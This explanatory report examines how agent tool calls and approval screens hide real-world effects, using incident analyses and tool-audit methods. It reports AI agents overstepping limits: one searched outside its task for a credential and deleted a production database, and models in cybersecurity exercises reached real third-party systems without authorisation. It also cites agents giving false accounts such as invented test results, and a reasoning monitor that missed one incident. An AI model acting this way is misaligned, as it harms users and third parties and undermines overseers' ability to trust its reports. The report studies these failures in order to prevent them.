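# When tool interfaces hide real-world consequences from AI agents and their approvers

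## From a tool call to its effects: the layers in between

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in steps, choosing an action at each one, such as editing a file, querying a database or sending a message. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured request with a tool's name and arguments, which other software carries out. In many systems a person must first approve the action, but that person usually sees little more than this request. Neither the request nor the approval screen has to include the call's *effect*, meaning what it will change or disclose in the world, such as which files will be deleted, who will receive the message, and whether anyone can undo the action.

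Asking a person to approve an agent's operations is standard practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual operations while the agent runs. The person who decides is the *approver*, and the screen or prompt they respond to is the *approval request*.

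### How an agent acts

The program around the model is the *harness*. It sends the model the user's message together with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call. The harness runs the call, perhaps after asking the approver, and returns the result as more text. The model then writes its next call, and this continues until it gives a final answer, sometimes after hundreds of rounds. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." When a developer supplies a tool, the model receives the developer's description and the results that come back, but not the tool's code.

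Some tools do one fixed thing, such as reading a file, while the shell tool accepts any command that a person could type into a terminal. Many others are *wrappers*, code that presents a service or command to the model as something simpler. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting such tools. Its *Tools* section (2026) lists the contents of a tool definition: a name, a description, a schema for the parameters and a few optional fields. One optional field carries *effect declarations*, machine-readable statements of what the tool does. The harness often doesn't pass these declarations on. While training their own small models, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, found that the model often received only the name, description and parameters. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project wrote on its blog in March that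 no client showed the declarations as context in approval prompts.

Kovalenko and Redchych also distinguish three kinds of call. A *read* inspects something without changing it. A *write* makes a change that someone can correct later. A *destructive* call makes a change that nobody can take back, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. They classify calls by consequence, so sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can undo the recipients' having read it, even though it only adds an item to the mailbox. (The MCP field contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a mail-sending tool could accurately be labelled "not destructive".) Separately, a call is *idempotent* if making it twice leaves the same state as making it once. Cancelling an order is both destructive and idempotent, while adding an item to a shopping cart is neither.

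### One command through every layer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a newly downloaded project running, and the model chooses to run the project's setup script with `python3 setup.py`. The script installs some packages, then empties and refills the database whose address is in a settings file. A colleague has left the address of the team's shared database in that file.

Before the call, the approver has seen nothing, while the model has the shell tool's description and a general idea of setup scripts from its training. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes the shell tool in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with the phrase "Executes shell commands in your environment", which applies to every command and so doesn't indicate what a particular one will do. If the model opened the script and the settings file earlier in the session, it also has their contents and could work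 out what the command would do, but nothing in the loop requires it to open them.

The tool call then contains the command and, in Claude Code, a short description of it. In Anthropic's guide to hooks (small scripts that run around tool calls), both come from the same tool input, so the model writes the description as well as the command. "Set up the project" would be an accurate description here, but it leaves out the database, possibly because the model never learned of it.

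Next the harness compares the command with its permission rules and asks for approval if the rules don't settle the matter. The example request in Anthropic's permissions documentation shows the line "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, a notice that the command requires approval, and four possible answers. For the setup script, the approver would see "Set up the project" and `python3 setup.py`. The model writes both, and neither is evidence of what the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this command as an example of an uninformative request, because it looks routine but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Answering "don't ask again" also authorises later versions of the script, because the saved rule matches the text of the command, which stays the same when someone edits the script. The MCP standard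 sets no higher bar. Under it, a person should be able to deny calls and clients should show that person the tool's inputs, which may not reveal the call's effects.

Often no person answers these requests. On several subscription plans, Claude Code now starts in an automatic mode in which a classifier decides most of them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool outputs, so it has the same problem as a human approver.

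After approval, the harness passes the command to the shell, which starts Python, which runs the file. Zhong and colleagues point out that rules the harness enforces inside its own file tools no longer apply, because other programs are doing the work. A wrapper around a remote service can hide more than a script does. If the same reset were a tool named `reset_database` that took no arguments, and the wrapper filled in the address and password, the address would not appear in the call, and the model could not open the wrapper's code to find it.

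The effect comes next, when the shared database loses its contents. Wu and colleagues describe two workspaces that show how little one can infer about a command's effect from its wording. In both, a user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The project's build file defines "clean" as deleting the build folder in one workspace, but as deleting the source code and the repository's history in the other.

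Finally, a result returns to the model. It may read "Setup complete" if the script's programmer chose to print that. Claude Code gives the model the full output of a successful command up to roughly 30,000 characters. For longer output, the model gets a short preview and the path of a file with the rest. If the main agent had delegated the job to a subagent (a further model session with its own context), it would receive only the subagent's closing text. In one of the incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent declared "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

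### When different situations look the same

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives this loss of information an exact form. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the reply never arrives. Perhaps the payment went through, perhaps it didn't. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, stress that the uncertainty lies entirely on the agent's side: in the world the payment either happened or did not, and "unknown" describes only what the software running the agent has observed. Write *h* and *h′* for the two possible histories, Γ(*h*) for what the interface lets the agent observe after *h*, and *A*(*h*) for the set of next actions that are safe after *h*. Wang calls the situation *operational ambiguity* when

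Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅.

The agent observes the same thing whether or not the payment went through, so it risks paying twice if it tries again and leaving the invoice unpaid if it moves on. A stronger model can better guess which case it is in, but no policy based on the same observation can guarantee the right step in both. An interface can fix this by providing evidence that distinguishes the cases, such as a payment status that the agent can look up. It can also make one action safe in both cases, for instance by making the payment idempotent, so that a repeated request doesn't pay twice.

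Wang's main example concerns the moment after a call, but the same reasoning applies to the moment before one. The command is identical in the two workspaces above but should be approved in only one, so an approver who reads only the command will sometimes be wrong, however hard they think. Opening the build file resolves the ambiguity, and with local scripts both the model and the approver can do that. They often can't inspect a remote service behind a wrapper, so the interface matters most there.

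### The facts that drop out

Six kinds of fact tend to get lost between a tool call and its real-world effects. The flight, supplier and budget examples below come from Trofimov and Novikov.

- Which environment is the target: the setup script resets whichever database the settings file names, a private test copy or the shared one.
- How many items the action affects: a delete command with a wildcard reads the same whether it matches three files or three thousand.
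- Whether anyone can undo it: the agent cancels a trip, and the airline keeps the money for a non-refundable ticket.
- Who will see it: a message to a mailing list has one address in the call and perhaps four hundred readers.
- What it triggers later: a supplier acts on an offer, and the agent's withdrawal of the offer doesn't reverse what the supplier did.
- How it combines with earlier steps: a €900 flight and a €700 hotel both book successfully, and together they break a €1,500 budget.

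The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises approvers to ask, before they say yes, which exact files, account or host the command touches, whether the target is resolved or rests on a broad wildcard, and whether the operation is reversible. The `npm test` request shows none of this, so an approver who follows the advice has to leave the screen and investigate.

Later consequences and combined effects are harder to describe because they are not properties of a single call, so no description of one tool could contain them. *Cordon* (2026) addresses this difficulty with a system that delays irreversible effects until it can check a whole task. An agent may need to read logs, run routine shell commands and send notifications the team expects, yet the sequence can do harm that no single step shows. The Model Context Protocol's blog post makes a similar point about an email search tool,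 whose risk depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. If another tool can send data out, the agent could leak the emails it finds.

### Why interfaces leave things out

A wrapper is meant to leave out detail. Someone who calls a tool to send an email does not want to handle the mail server's protocol, and there are practical reasons to show a model even less. Wang cites Anthropic as reporting that the tool definitions in a representative setup with several servers can take up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) before any work begins, and that models get worse at choosing tools as the number of visible tools grows.

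Complete reports of effects are no better. Wu and colleagues recorded every system call, the low-level requests a program makes to the operating system, while an agent's commands ran. One script that supposedly checked a project's dependencies produced a 165 KB trace. Cut to 3.4 KB, the trace still showed that the script had read a file of credentials and then tried to connect to outside addresses. An approver given the full trace would very likely have missed this among the other details.

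A reasonable test of whether an interface must preserve a fact, in the spirit of Wang's definition, is whether a different value of that fact would change the right decision. By this test, the interface should identify the database but can almost always omit the connection's port number. A tool's developer cannot settle the whole list in advance, because it depends partly on the task. Wu and colleagues note that deleting the same files can be what one user asked for and a disaster for another.

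### Not shown, or shown and not read

When an approver allows something harmful, the screen may not have shown the consequence, or it may have shown it and the approver overlooked it. In the first case, someone has to add the missing information, and telling approvers to be more careful won't help. In the second, more text will probably make matters worse, and it is better to ask for approval less often or make the important line hard to miss.

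Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* why people stop reading approval requests. An agent's user is trying to get their own work done while also granting permissions, checking accuracy and foreseeing side effects, and the material arrives faster than anyone can review it. As requests accumulate, the user's attention to them declines, an effect called *approval fatigue*. They also argue that having a human in the loop means little unless that person can independently see what is happening in it.

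It is not always clear whether an approval screen shows a consequence. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which the user wanted one word replaced in one file. The screen displayed a chain of shell commands: a check that the file exists, an error message, a substitution and a search. Someone fluent in shell scripts could work out the effect, but most other people could not. It seems fairest to count a consequence as shown only if an approver with the skills the product assumes could state it after reading the whole screen. By that standard, `python3 setup.py` does not show its consequences to any approver.

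The failures also reinforce each other. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative requests together drive users to allow everything, some of them by switching the requests off altogether (the "YOLO mode" of the title). If an accident happens after a user has switched them off, the user had no screen to read that day, but the uninformative screens of earlier weeks may be part of the cause.

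Another problem arises when a model has the relevant fact and acts anyway. In some of the reports behind the same study, agents acknowledged a user's instruction and then ignored it; one explained that it gets focused on the problem and skips "the step of checking the rules". A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, and the contents of its context before the call are better evidence. Harnesses compress long sessions, so an early instruction may have dropped out. Zhong and colleagues count those evicted instructions separately, because even a better model cannot follow a rule it no longer has. If the fact was still in context, a more informative tool description is unlikely to change what the model does, but a rule that blocks the action or an approver who can see the effect might.

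## Diagnosing an incident: what was hidden, and from whom

To tell these failures apart, an investigator has to reconstruct what the model and the approver could see just before the harmful tool call. Most public accounts start from the damage and from the explanation the agent gave when its user demanded one, and neither establishes what was visible at the time.

### Four questions about the moment before the call

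It helps to begin by writing the missing fact in one sentence specific enough to look for in a log, such as "the address in the settings file belongs to the team's shared database". "The command was dangerous" is too vague. Often more than one fact is missing, and then four questions need to be asked about each.

1. Did the model have the fact in its context when it wrote the call? The evidence is the session log up to that point: the tool descriptions, the files and results the model had read, the user's instructions, and any place where the harness compressed the session and may have dropped something.
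2. What did the approver see, if the harness asked anyone? The investigator needs the actual text of the request. If a saved rule or an automatic mode answered it, the approver saw nothing, and it would be wrong to record that as inattention.
3. Was the fact available anywhere? It may have been in a file the model could have opened, in a service's records, in a manual, or only in a colleague's head. If only the service had it, rewriting the approval screen won't help until the service reports it.
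4. Would showing the fact plausibly have changed the outcome? The best evidence comes from rerunning the model many times from just before the call, with the fact inserted in some runs and left out of others. Where nobody can do that, the agent's conduct gives some indication: whether it checked anything first, and whether it stopped once it learned the truth.

If the answer to the last question is no, the omission is still a fault, and someone also has to limit what the agent can do. The answers can also differ between the model and the approver, for instance when the model has read a script that the approver never opened.

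### What 290 public reports contain

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report faults to a program's developers, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. The 290 reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks (exploits) and 83 flaws without demonstrated impact (weaknesses).

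The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions for labelling causes and consequences. An agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. One report can have several causes, so the counts below add up to far more than 290.

| Where the fault lay | Cause | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model (168 reports) | The action did not match the user's intent | 130 |
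| | The model did not follow an instruction | 56 |
| | The model followed an attacker's planted instructions | 21 |
| Harness (218 reports) | A shell command got around the rules on built-in tools | 77 |
| | A filter read the command instead of its effect | 52 |
| | A sandbox blocked legitimate work or left reachable files unprotected | 41 |
| | A fixed policy was too permissive or too strict | 130 |
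| User (105 reports) | Automatic approval | 80 |
| | An uninformative approval request | 31 |

The 52 filter failures resemble the errors of an approver who reads only the command. To prevent deletion by matching names, a filter has to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many alternatives. A permitted command can also do harm when it gets unusual arguments. Adding more rules doesn't solve this. The default filter in VS Code Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, has 122 rules in about 5,600 lines of code, but it still classifies commands by their text.

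The two user causes apply to 80 and 31 reports, but only 105 reports have a user cause, so six must have both. Neither label covers cases where the request showed the consequence clearly and the user approved it without reading, so the study provides little evidence of how common that failure is. The count of 31 is probably low, because someone who has just lost a folder has little reason to describe the wording of the request, and a user with automatic approval had no request to describe.

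Zhong and colleagues assessed consequences only for the 207 incidents and exploits. Where a report made the agent's reaction clear, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. The 68% matters for diagnosis because it concerns what the tool returned to the agent. An agent that has no sign of the damage can't stop, and may well build further work on it. Where the researchers could judge recovery, the loss was permanent in 40% of reports (total in 23%, partial in 17%), took the user substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to repair in 31%. Some 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project folder, where version control usually doesn't help.

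None of these figures is an accident rate, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions took place over the same two years. The collection also includes only cases that someone noticed and cared enough to describe in public, which skews some of the numbers. Few people post about a file they restored in ten seconds, so 40% probably overstates the share of permanent losses among all accidents. 83% of affected users noticed the harm at once, but users who never notice don't write reports; security researchers reported the 8% of cases in which the victim stayed unaware. People also file GitHub issues to complain about a product, which may inflate the harness's share of the blame. The 97 reports about Claude Code, the most for any harness, partly reflect how many people use it and where they go to complain.

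The researchers also built a filesystem that displays effects and holds them back, so their categories may favor faults that such a system would fix. Still, the reports are good evidence that these failures happen, and happen together. Each entry is only as reliable as the account it is based on, and the best-known accident of 2026 shows how much that reliability can vary.

### PocketOS, April 2026

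PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database (the one its customers were using) in nine seconds. Retellings disagree about basic facts. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes the credential as an AWS key, which suggests that Amazon was the provider. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) states that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Cursor is another company's product.

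PocketOS and the hosting company Railway are in dispute, but they agree on the provider and the credential. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway by Abdelwahab, print the same command. It is a request to Railway's API, authorised by a Railway token, to delete one storage volume.

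By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume. It found the token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains.

At least two facts were missing at that moment: the volume held production data, and a deletion through this route took effect at once.

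Neither account includes the session log, so what the model had in its context is only partly known. The command identifies the volume by a string of letters and digits and doesn't name an environment. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked. This is consistent with the command, but the model wrote it after the deletion, in response to an accusation. The agent did have instructions against similar actions. The rule it quoted forbids destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requests them, but it doesn't strictly cover deleting a storage volume, which is not a git command.

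Crane mentions no approval request, and Railway's interface did not prompt for confirmation. If Cursor had displayed the command, the approver would have seen from `volumeDelete` that a volume would be deleted, but not that it held the company's live data. An approver who knew the agent was working in staging might reasonably have approved the command.

Railway had both missing facts. Abdelwahab explains that its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, while its API deleted volumes immediately. Someone who had learned from the dashboard that deletions were reversible would have been wrong about the API. The agent could probably have looked up the volume's environment, since it held a token with access to the whole account.

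The token's power to delete volumes had been hidden from Crane himself long before the session. He writes that nothing in Railway's token-creation process warned him that a token for domain changes could do this, and that he would not have stored it had he known. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious, but the two disagree about what choices existed. Crane calls every token "effectively root", meaning all-powerful, whereas Abdelwahab lists narrower ones limited to a single workspace, a project, or one environment within a project. Both can be largely right, because the narrower tokens limit *where* a token works, and Crane also wanted to limit *what* it could do. Even so, a token confined to staging would probably have prevented this accident.

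Even the extent of the loss was unclear. Crane believed that the volume's backups had been deleted with it, and restored his data from a three-month-old backup. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, and Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that both sides said the data was back by 30 April. A researcher who labelled this case from Crane's original post would have recorded a permanent loss.

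If the agent's explanation was accurate, the word "production" in the right place may well have stopped it. But by then the agent had searched outside its task for a credential and decided on a deletion that nobody had requested, which would have been a poor decision in staging too. An environment label would have lowered the risk without correcting the agent's poor judgment. A narrower token or a delay works regardless of the model's assumptions. Railway chose the delay, and deletions through its API now wait 48 hours.

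### Production mistaken for a disposable copy

Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website on 28 July 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer had connected the agent directly to that database and let it run commands and repair the schema (the definition of the tables). According to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from a widely used database toolkit, and supplied the live database's address under the option `--shadow-database-url`.

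A shadow database is a scratch copy in which Prisma replays a project's past schema changes to work out what the tables should look like. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains on Prisma's behalf that the tool wipes this copy at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually creates the copy itself, but many hosting providers don't allow that, so someone has to enter an address. Here the tool wiped all 22 tables and rebuilt from an outdated set of changes. Two tables vanished because that set had never included them.

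The missing fact was that the command would erase whatever database was at that address. The command's name suggests otherwise, since a "diff" normally compares two things without changing either. The model had the address, because it wrote it into the call. Without the log, we can't tell whether it had lost track of which database the address pointed to or had overlooked what Prisma does to a shadow database, and those two mistakes need different remedies.

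Nobody was asked to approve the command. Antipov recommends requiring confirmation for every `prisma migrate` command, which would at least have produced a request. But the request would have shown only a comparison command and a long database address. To see the danger, the developer, a self-described "vibe coder" (someone who builds software mainly by instructing a model), would have needed to know how Prisma treats shadow databases. Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the main and shadow databases. The tool could also have checked the supposedly disposable database and stopped when it found 22 tables of live content.

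In this case, showing the agent the fact would probably have worked. Within minutes the agent broke off its usual progress reports, wrote that it had to check for damage, and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The 68% of agents that carried on did not react this way, which suggests that this agent would have acted on the information if it had come a little earlier. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Madden argues more generally that such accidents are failures of tools and that warnings don't work on agents. Prisma has an interest in that argument because it sells the remedy, a new version with no shadow database, but the argument is sound for this command.

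We can establish much less about other cases. In September, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the agent was rebuilding a test environment. The agent treated junctions, which are Windows links to folders elsewhere, as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. Windows records which folders are junctions, so that information was available. But the coverage relies on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted, and the first two questions may never be answered.

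### When the model receives a false description

Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 began with a false statement to the models, rather than an omission in the interface as in the accidents above. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises from the same outside partner. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access and was working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems. No person approved individual steps, and the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

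Anthropic's September paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task. This revised Anthropic's first account, in July, which said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. That account would mean that the model lacked one fact, which a correct prompt would have supplied. In the September paper, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements alone.

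The researchers had the full logs, so they could properly test the first and fourth questions. The clearest results concern Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. The researchers showed each tool result from its run, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. For about 1% of its actions during the run, the model had clearly stated in its reasoning that the systems were real. So the signs were in its context, and the model could recognise them. This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the separate copies had not read the run's prompt, which declared everything a simulation. Any reader who trusted that prompt would have interpreted the results differently.

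The researchers reran the model from two points in the log, after editing the preceding material to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. At one of these points, the edits raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the surroundings might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original course of action in every run only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

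Plainly correcting the false description would have prevented much of the harm. But the model had enough evidence to doubt the description and did not act on that doubt. For people who design tool output, stating outright that a system is live is different in practice from leaving clues that a model could use to infer it.

The other models in the same kind of exercise needed different facts. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it. No prompt had listed which systems were in scope. When the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the action, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so the missing information was about authorisation. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and drew the wrong conclusion. The researchers reran its exercise from the point where its assigned target had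 stopped responding, this time offering a penalty-free way to end the exercise. The model accepted in every rerun, so part of what it had lacked at that point was an acceptable way to stop.

Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the named systems was the last thing in its context, but in 40% when three more of its own turns followed the reminder. A log may therefore show that the model recently received the relevant instruction, even though the instruction had already become much less effective.

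These experiments have weaknesses. The reruns started in the middle of a session, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already begun. Other language models graded the results. Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than any single percentage. The company was also investigating its own products, and has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

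Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on that reasoning and also classified the environment as simulated.

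## Auditing a tool and declaring what it does

Some of these accidents began with a tool whose effects nobody had checked beforehand. A single trial of `prisma migrate diff` with throwaway databases would have shown that the command empties one of them. To audit a tool, someone runs such trials systematically, judges how serious the observed changes are, and records that judgment as an effect declaration. A harness can then use the declaration to decide, for example, which calls need a person's approval.

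### Comparing the state before and after a call

*CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) audited 128 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of how well models call tools. The functions belong to eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging app, a trading account and a travel-booking site. The test gives the model a description of each function's arguments and return values, but none of the 128 descriptions mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays. The model has to guess these effects from names such as `rm` and `book_flight`.

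Because the services are simulated, the researchers could copy their state at any moment. Their method has five steps.

1. Record the state, including internal values that users never see. The researchers left out four items that would have produced false alarms, among them the random-number generators and a clock reading.
2. Make the call and check that it succeeded. A failed call is poor evidence that a function changes nothing, and some functions fail quietly, returning a "false" status instead of an error.
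3. Compare the new state with the old one. If any successful call changed something, the function is a write. Otherwise it is a read.
4. Make the same call again from the new state. If the repeat changes nothing in any trial, the function is idempotent.
5. List everything that the successful calls changed, and replace particular names with placeholders, so that "message 17" becomes "a message". This list is the function's *footprint*.

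The effect of a call depends on its arguments and starting state, so a single trial is not enough. The researchers replayed 800 reference solutions and 4,388 logged conversations of six models. The models' mistakes exercised cases that correct solutions never reach. The researchers then called each function from up to 40 starting states per service, aiming for 20 successful calls. One function, a temperature lookup, fails by design. They declared it a read because it changed nothing in 82 failed calls, which is weaker evidence than successful calls would provide.

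They counted 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes were not idempotent. Some of the results are hard to guess from the descriptions. Deleting a file, creating a folder and cancelling an order are all idempotent because the second attempt fails harmlessly, but copying a file is not. Moving into a named subfolder with `cd` is also idempotent, but `cd ..` moves up another level each time. A single flag for `cd` is therefore wrong for some calls, and a cautious declaration has to describe the worst case.

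The comparison finds only the effects that the snapshot covers. In the simulator, contacting customer support changes nothing and placing an order does not reduce the account balance. The comparison alone would therefore classify a message to customer support as a read, although in reality someone receives it. The comparison misses more effects with real services, because an auditor can copy their own database but not a stranger's inbox or a supplier's order book. Even with Prisma, a snapshot of only the main database would have missed the wiping of a separate shadow database.

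For a real service, then, an auditor needs a test account, a copy of the data and some test recipients whose inboxes they can open. It also makes sense to add a sixth step, trying to undo the change, because comparing states shows that a record is gone but not whether anyone can get it back. At Railway, this step would have exposed the difference between deleting a volume through the dashboard and through the API. The auditor needs to test the same operation separately through every route an agent can take to it, and again when the service changes.

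### Where observation ends and judgment begins

The comparison separates reads from writes but can't determine which writes are destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych used three signals from the comparisons to propose candidates: an entry disappeared, a balance changed, or something new appeared in another person's inbox, timeline or thread. Kovalenko, Redchych and two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, then each labelled all 128 functions without seeing the others' answers.

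Their agreement was good but far from complete. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several annotators on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 on the 49 writes and 0.80 on all 128 functions. All four gave the same label to 38 of the writes. The disputed cases include these:

- Overwriting a file's contents (`echo`): both models considered this destructive, and neither author did.
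- Removing an empty folder (`rmdir`): both authors considered it destructive, and neither model did.
- Filing a support ticket (`create_ticket`): the models counted this as reaching other people, and the authors did not.
- Cancelling an order: one of the models dissented from the view that this is destructive.
- Moving a file (`mv`): one author alone labelled it destructive, because the file disappears from its old location.

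More trials would not resolve these disputes. The state comparison shows exactly what `echo` does to a file, but the annotators still have to decide whether replacing text counts as deletion. Everyone can see that a ticket was created, but they can reasonably disagree about whether a ticket in a queue has "reached" anyone.

The researchers counted a function as destructive if any annotator had labelled it so, which gave 24 destructive functions. They rejected a majority vote because the two models come from the same company and agreed on 48 of the 49 writes, so one shared opinion would have decided every tie. Their rule is reasonable for safety work, but oddly, it labels `mv` destructive, the same label they had earlier chosen themselves and then cited as evidence that labelling by hand is error-prone. There is no independent answer against which to check a label at this boundary.

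Published numbers depend heavily on which functions count as destructive. Across the benchmark, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls under one author's list of 16 functions and 201 under the final list of 24. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so comparing models on one list is fairly safe, but comparing destructive-call counts from studies with different lists is not.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with this boundary in *When Neither Side Confirms*, a separate audit of real tools. They read the source code of tools in the official MCP registry instead of running them. They called a tool destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two models from different companies labelled 366 tools and agreed on 89%, with a kappa of 0.70. Kappa was 0.93 when the same models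 classified how each tool asks for confirmation, which is a question about what the code does.

Two people then labelled 60 of those tools. They were sure whether 56 were destructive, and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models had called an action destructive that the people judged reversible or harmless. In CAREFUL-Bench, however, the annotator with the longest list of destructive functions was a human, so models may not always be the more cautious auditors. An organisation that audits its own tools would do better to settle recurring questions in writing first, such as whether overwriting or a ticket counts as destructive, and to record a reason for each disputed label, as Kovalenko and Redchych did.

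### The parts of a declaration

The same two researchers, Kovalenko and Redchych, had earlier built EffectWorld, a simulated office and online shop in which every tool declares its effect type. The types are the read, write and destructive calls described earlier, plus *pure* calls, and each type has a rule of conduct.

| Effect type | What a call does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
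| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the value is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has been written since |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Create an event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches people or moves money | Place an order | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

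Comparing the state before and after a call can't distinguish pure tools from tools that only read data, since neither changes anything. To tell them apart, an auditor has to look at the code or check whether the result changes when the stored data changes.

Besides the type, a declaration contains an idempotence flag and a footprint. In EffectWorld the footprint covers both what a tool reads and what it writes. The tool that updates a calendar event has the footprint `event:{event_id}`, and the tool that searches the calendar reads `event:*`, meaning any event. When the model writes a call, software can replace the placeholder with the actual identifier. The footprint can therefore direct an approver to the specific event or order at stake, which the type can't do because it is the same for every call to a tool. Software can also use footprints to check whether two calls touch the same thing,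 and so whether an agent read an event before changing it.

Three common tools could have the following declarations. The types and flags for sending an email and cancelling an order come from EffectWorld. The other entries are illustrations in the same notation.

| | Send email | Move file | Cancel order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect type | Destructive | Destructive if it can overwrite a file, otherwise write | Destructive |
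| Idempotent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes to | `mailbox:{sender}`, `mailbox:{recipient}` | `file:{source}`, `file:{destination}` | `order:{order_id}`, `payment:{order_id}` |

Sending an email twice gives the recipient two emails, so the flag is "no". The footprint includes the recipient's mailbox, which an auditor who listed only the observed changes would have left out because the sender's software can't inspect it.

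Moving a file is harder to classify. The user can move the file back if nothing was at the destination, but many tools replace an existing file there without warning, and its contents are lost. The declaration covers every call to the tool, so it has to allow for the overwrite. If the developer makes the tool refuse to replace existing files, "write" is accurate. A second identical call normally fails because the file is no longer at the old location, so the move is idempotent.

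Idempotence is a poor indicator of danger, as cancelling an order shows. Repeating the cancellation does no further harm, but the first one may already have lost the customer the original price or the last item in stock. One annotator didn't consider cancellation destructive, perhaps because the customer can order again, but the new order may not be on the same terms.

### The Model Context Protocol's annotations

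The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional field for declaring a tool's effects, `annotations`, but it can hold only part of this information. The current schema, dated 28 July 2026, defines a display title and four true-or-false hints for the field.

| Field | Meaning if true | Value if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True |
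| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open range of outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The hints about destruction and repetition apply only to tools that are not read-only. By default, a client (the program that connects to the tool) should assume that an unlabelled tool modifies things, may do so destructively, can't safely be repeated and reaches the outside world.

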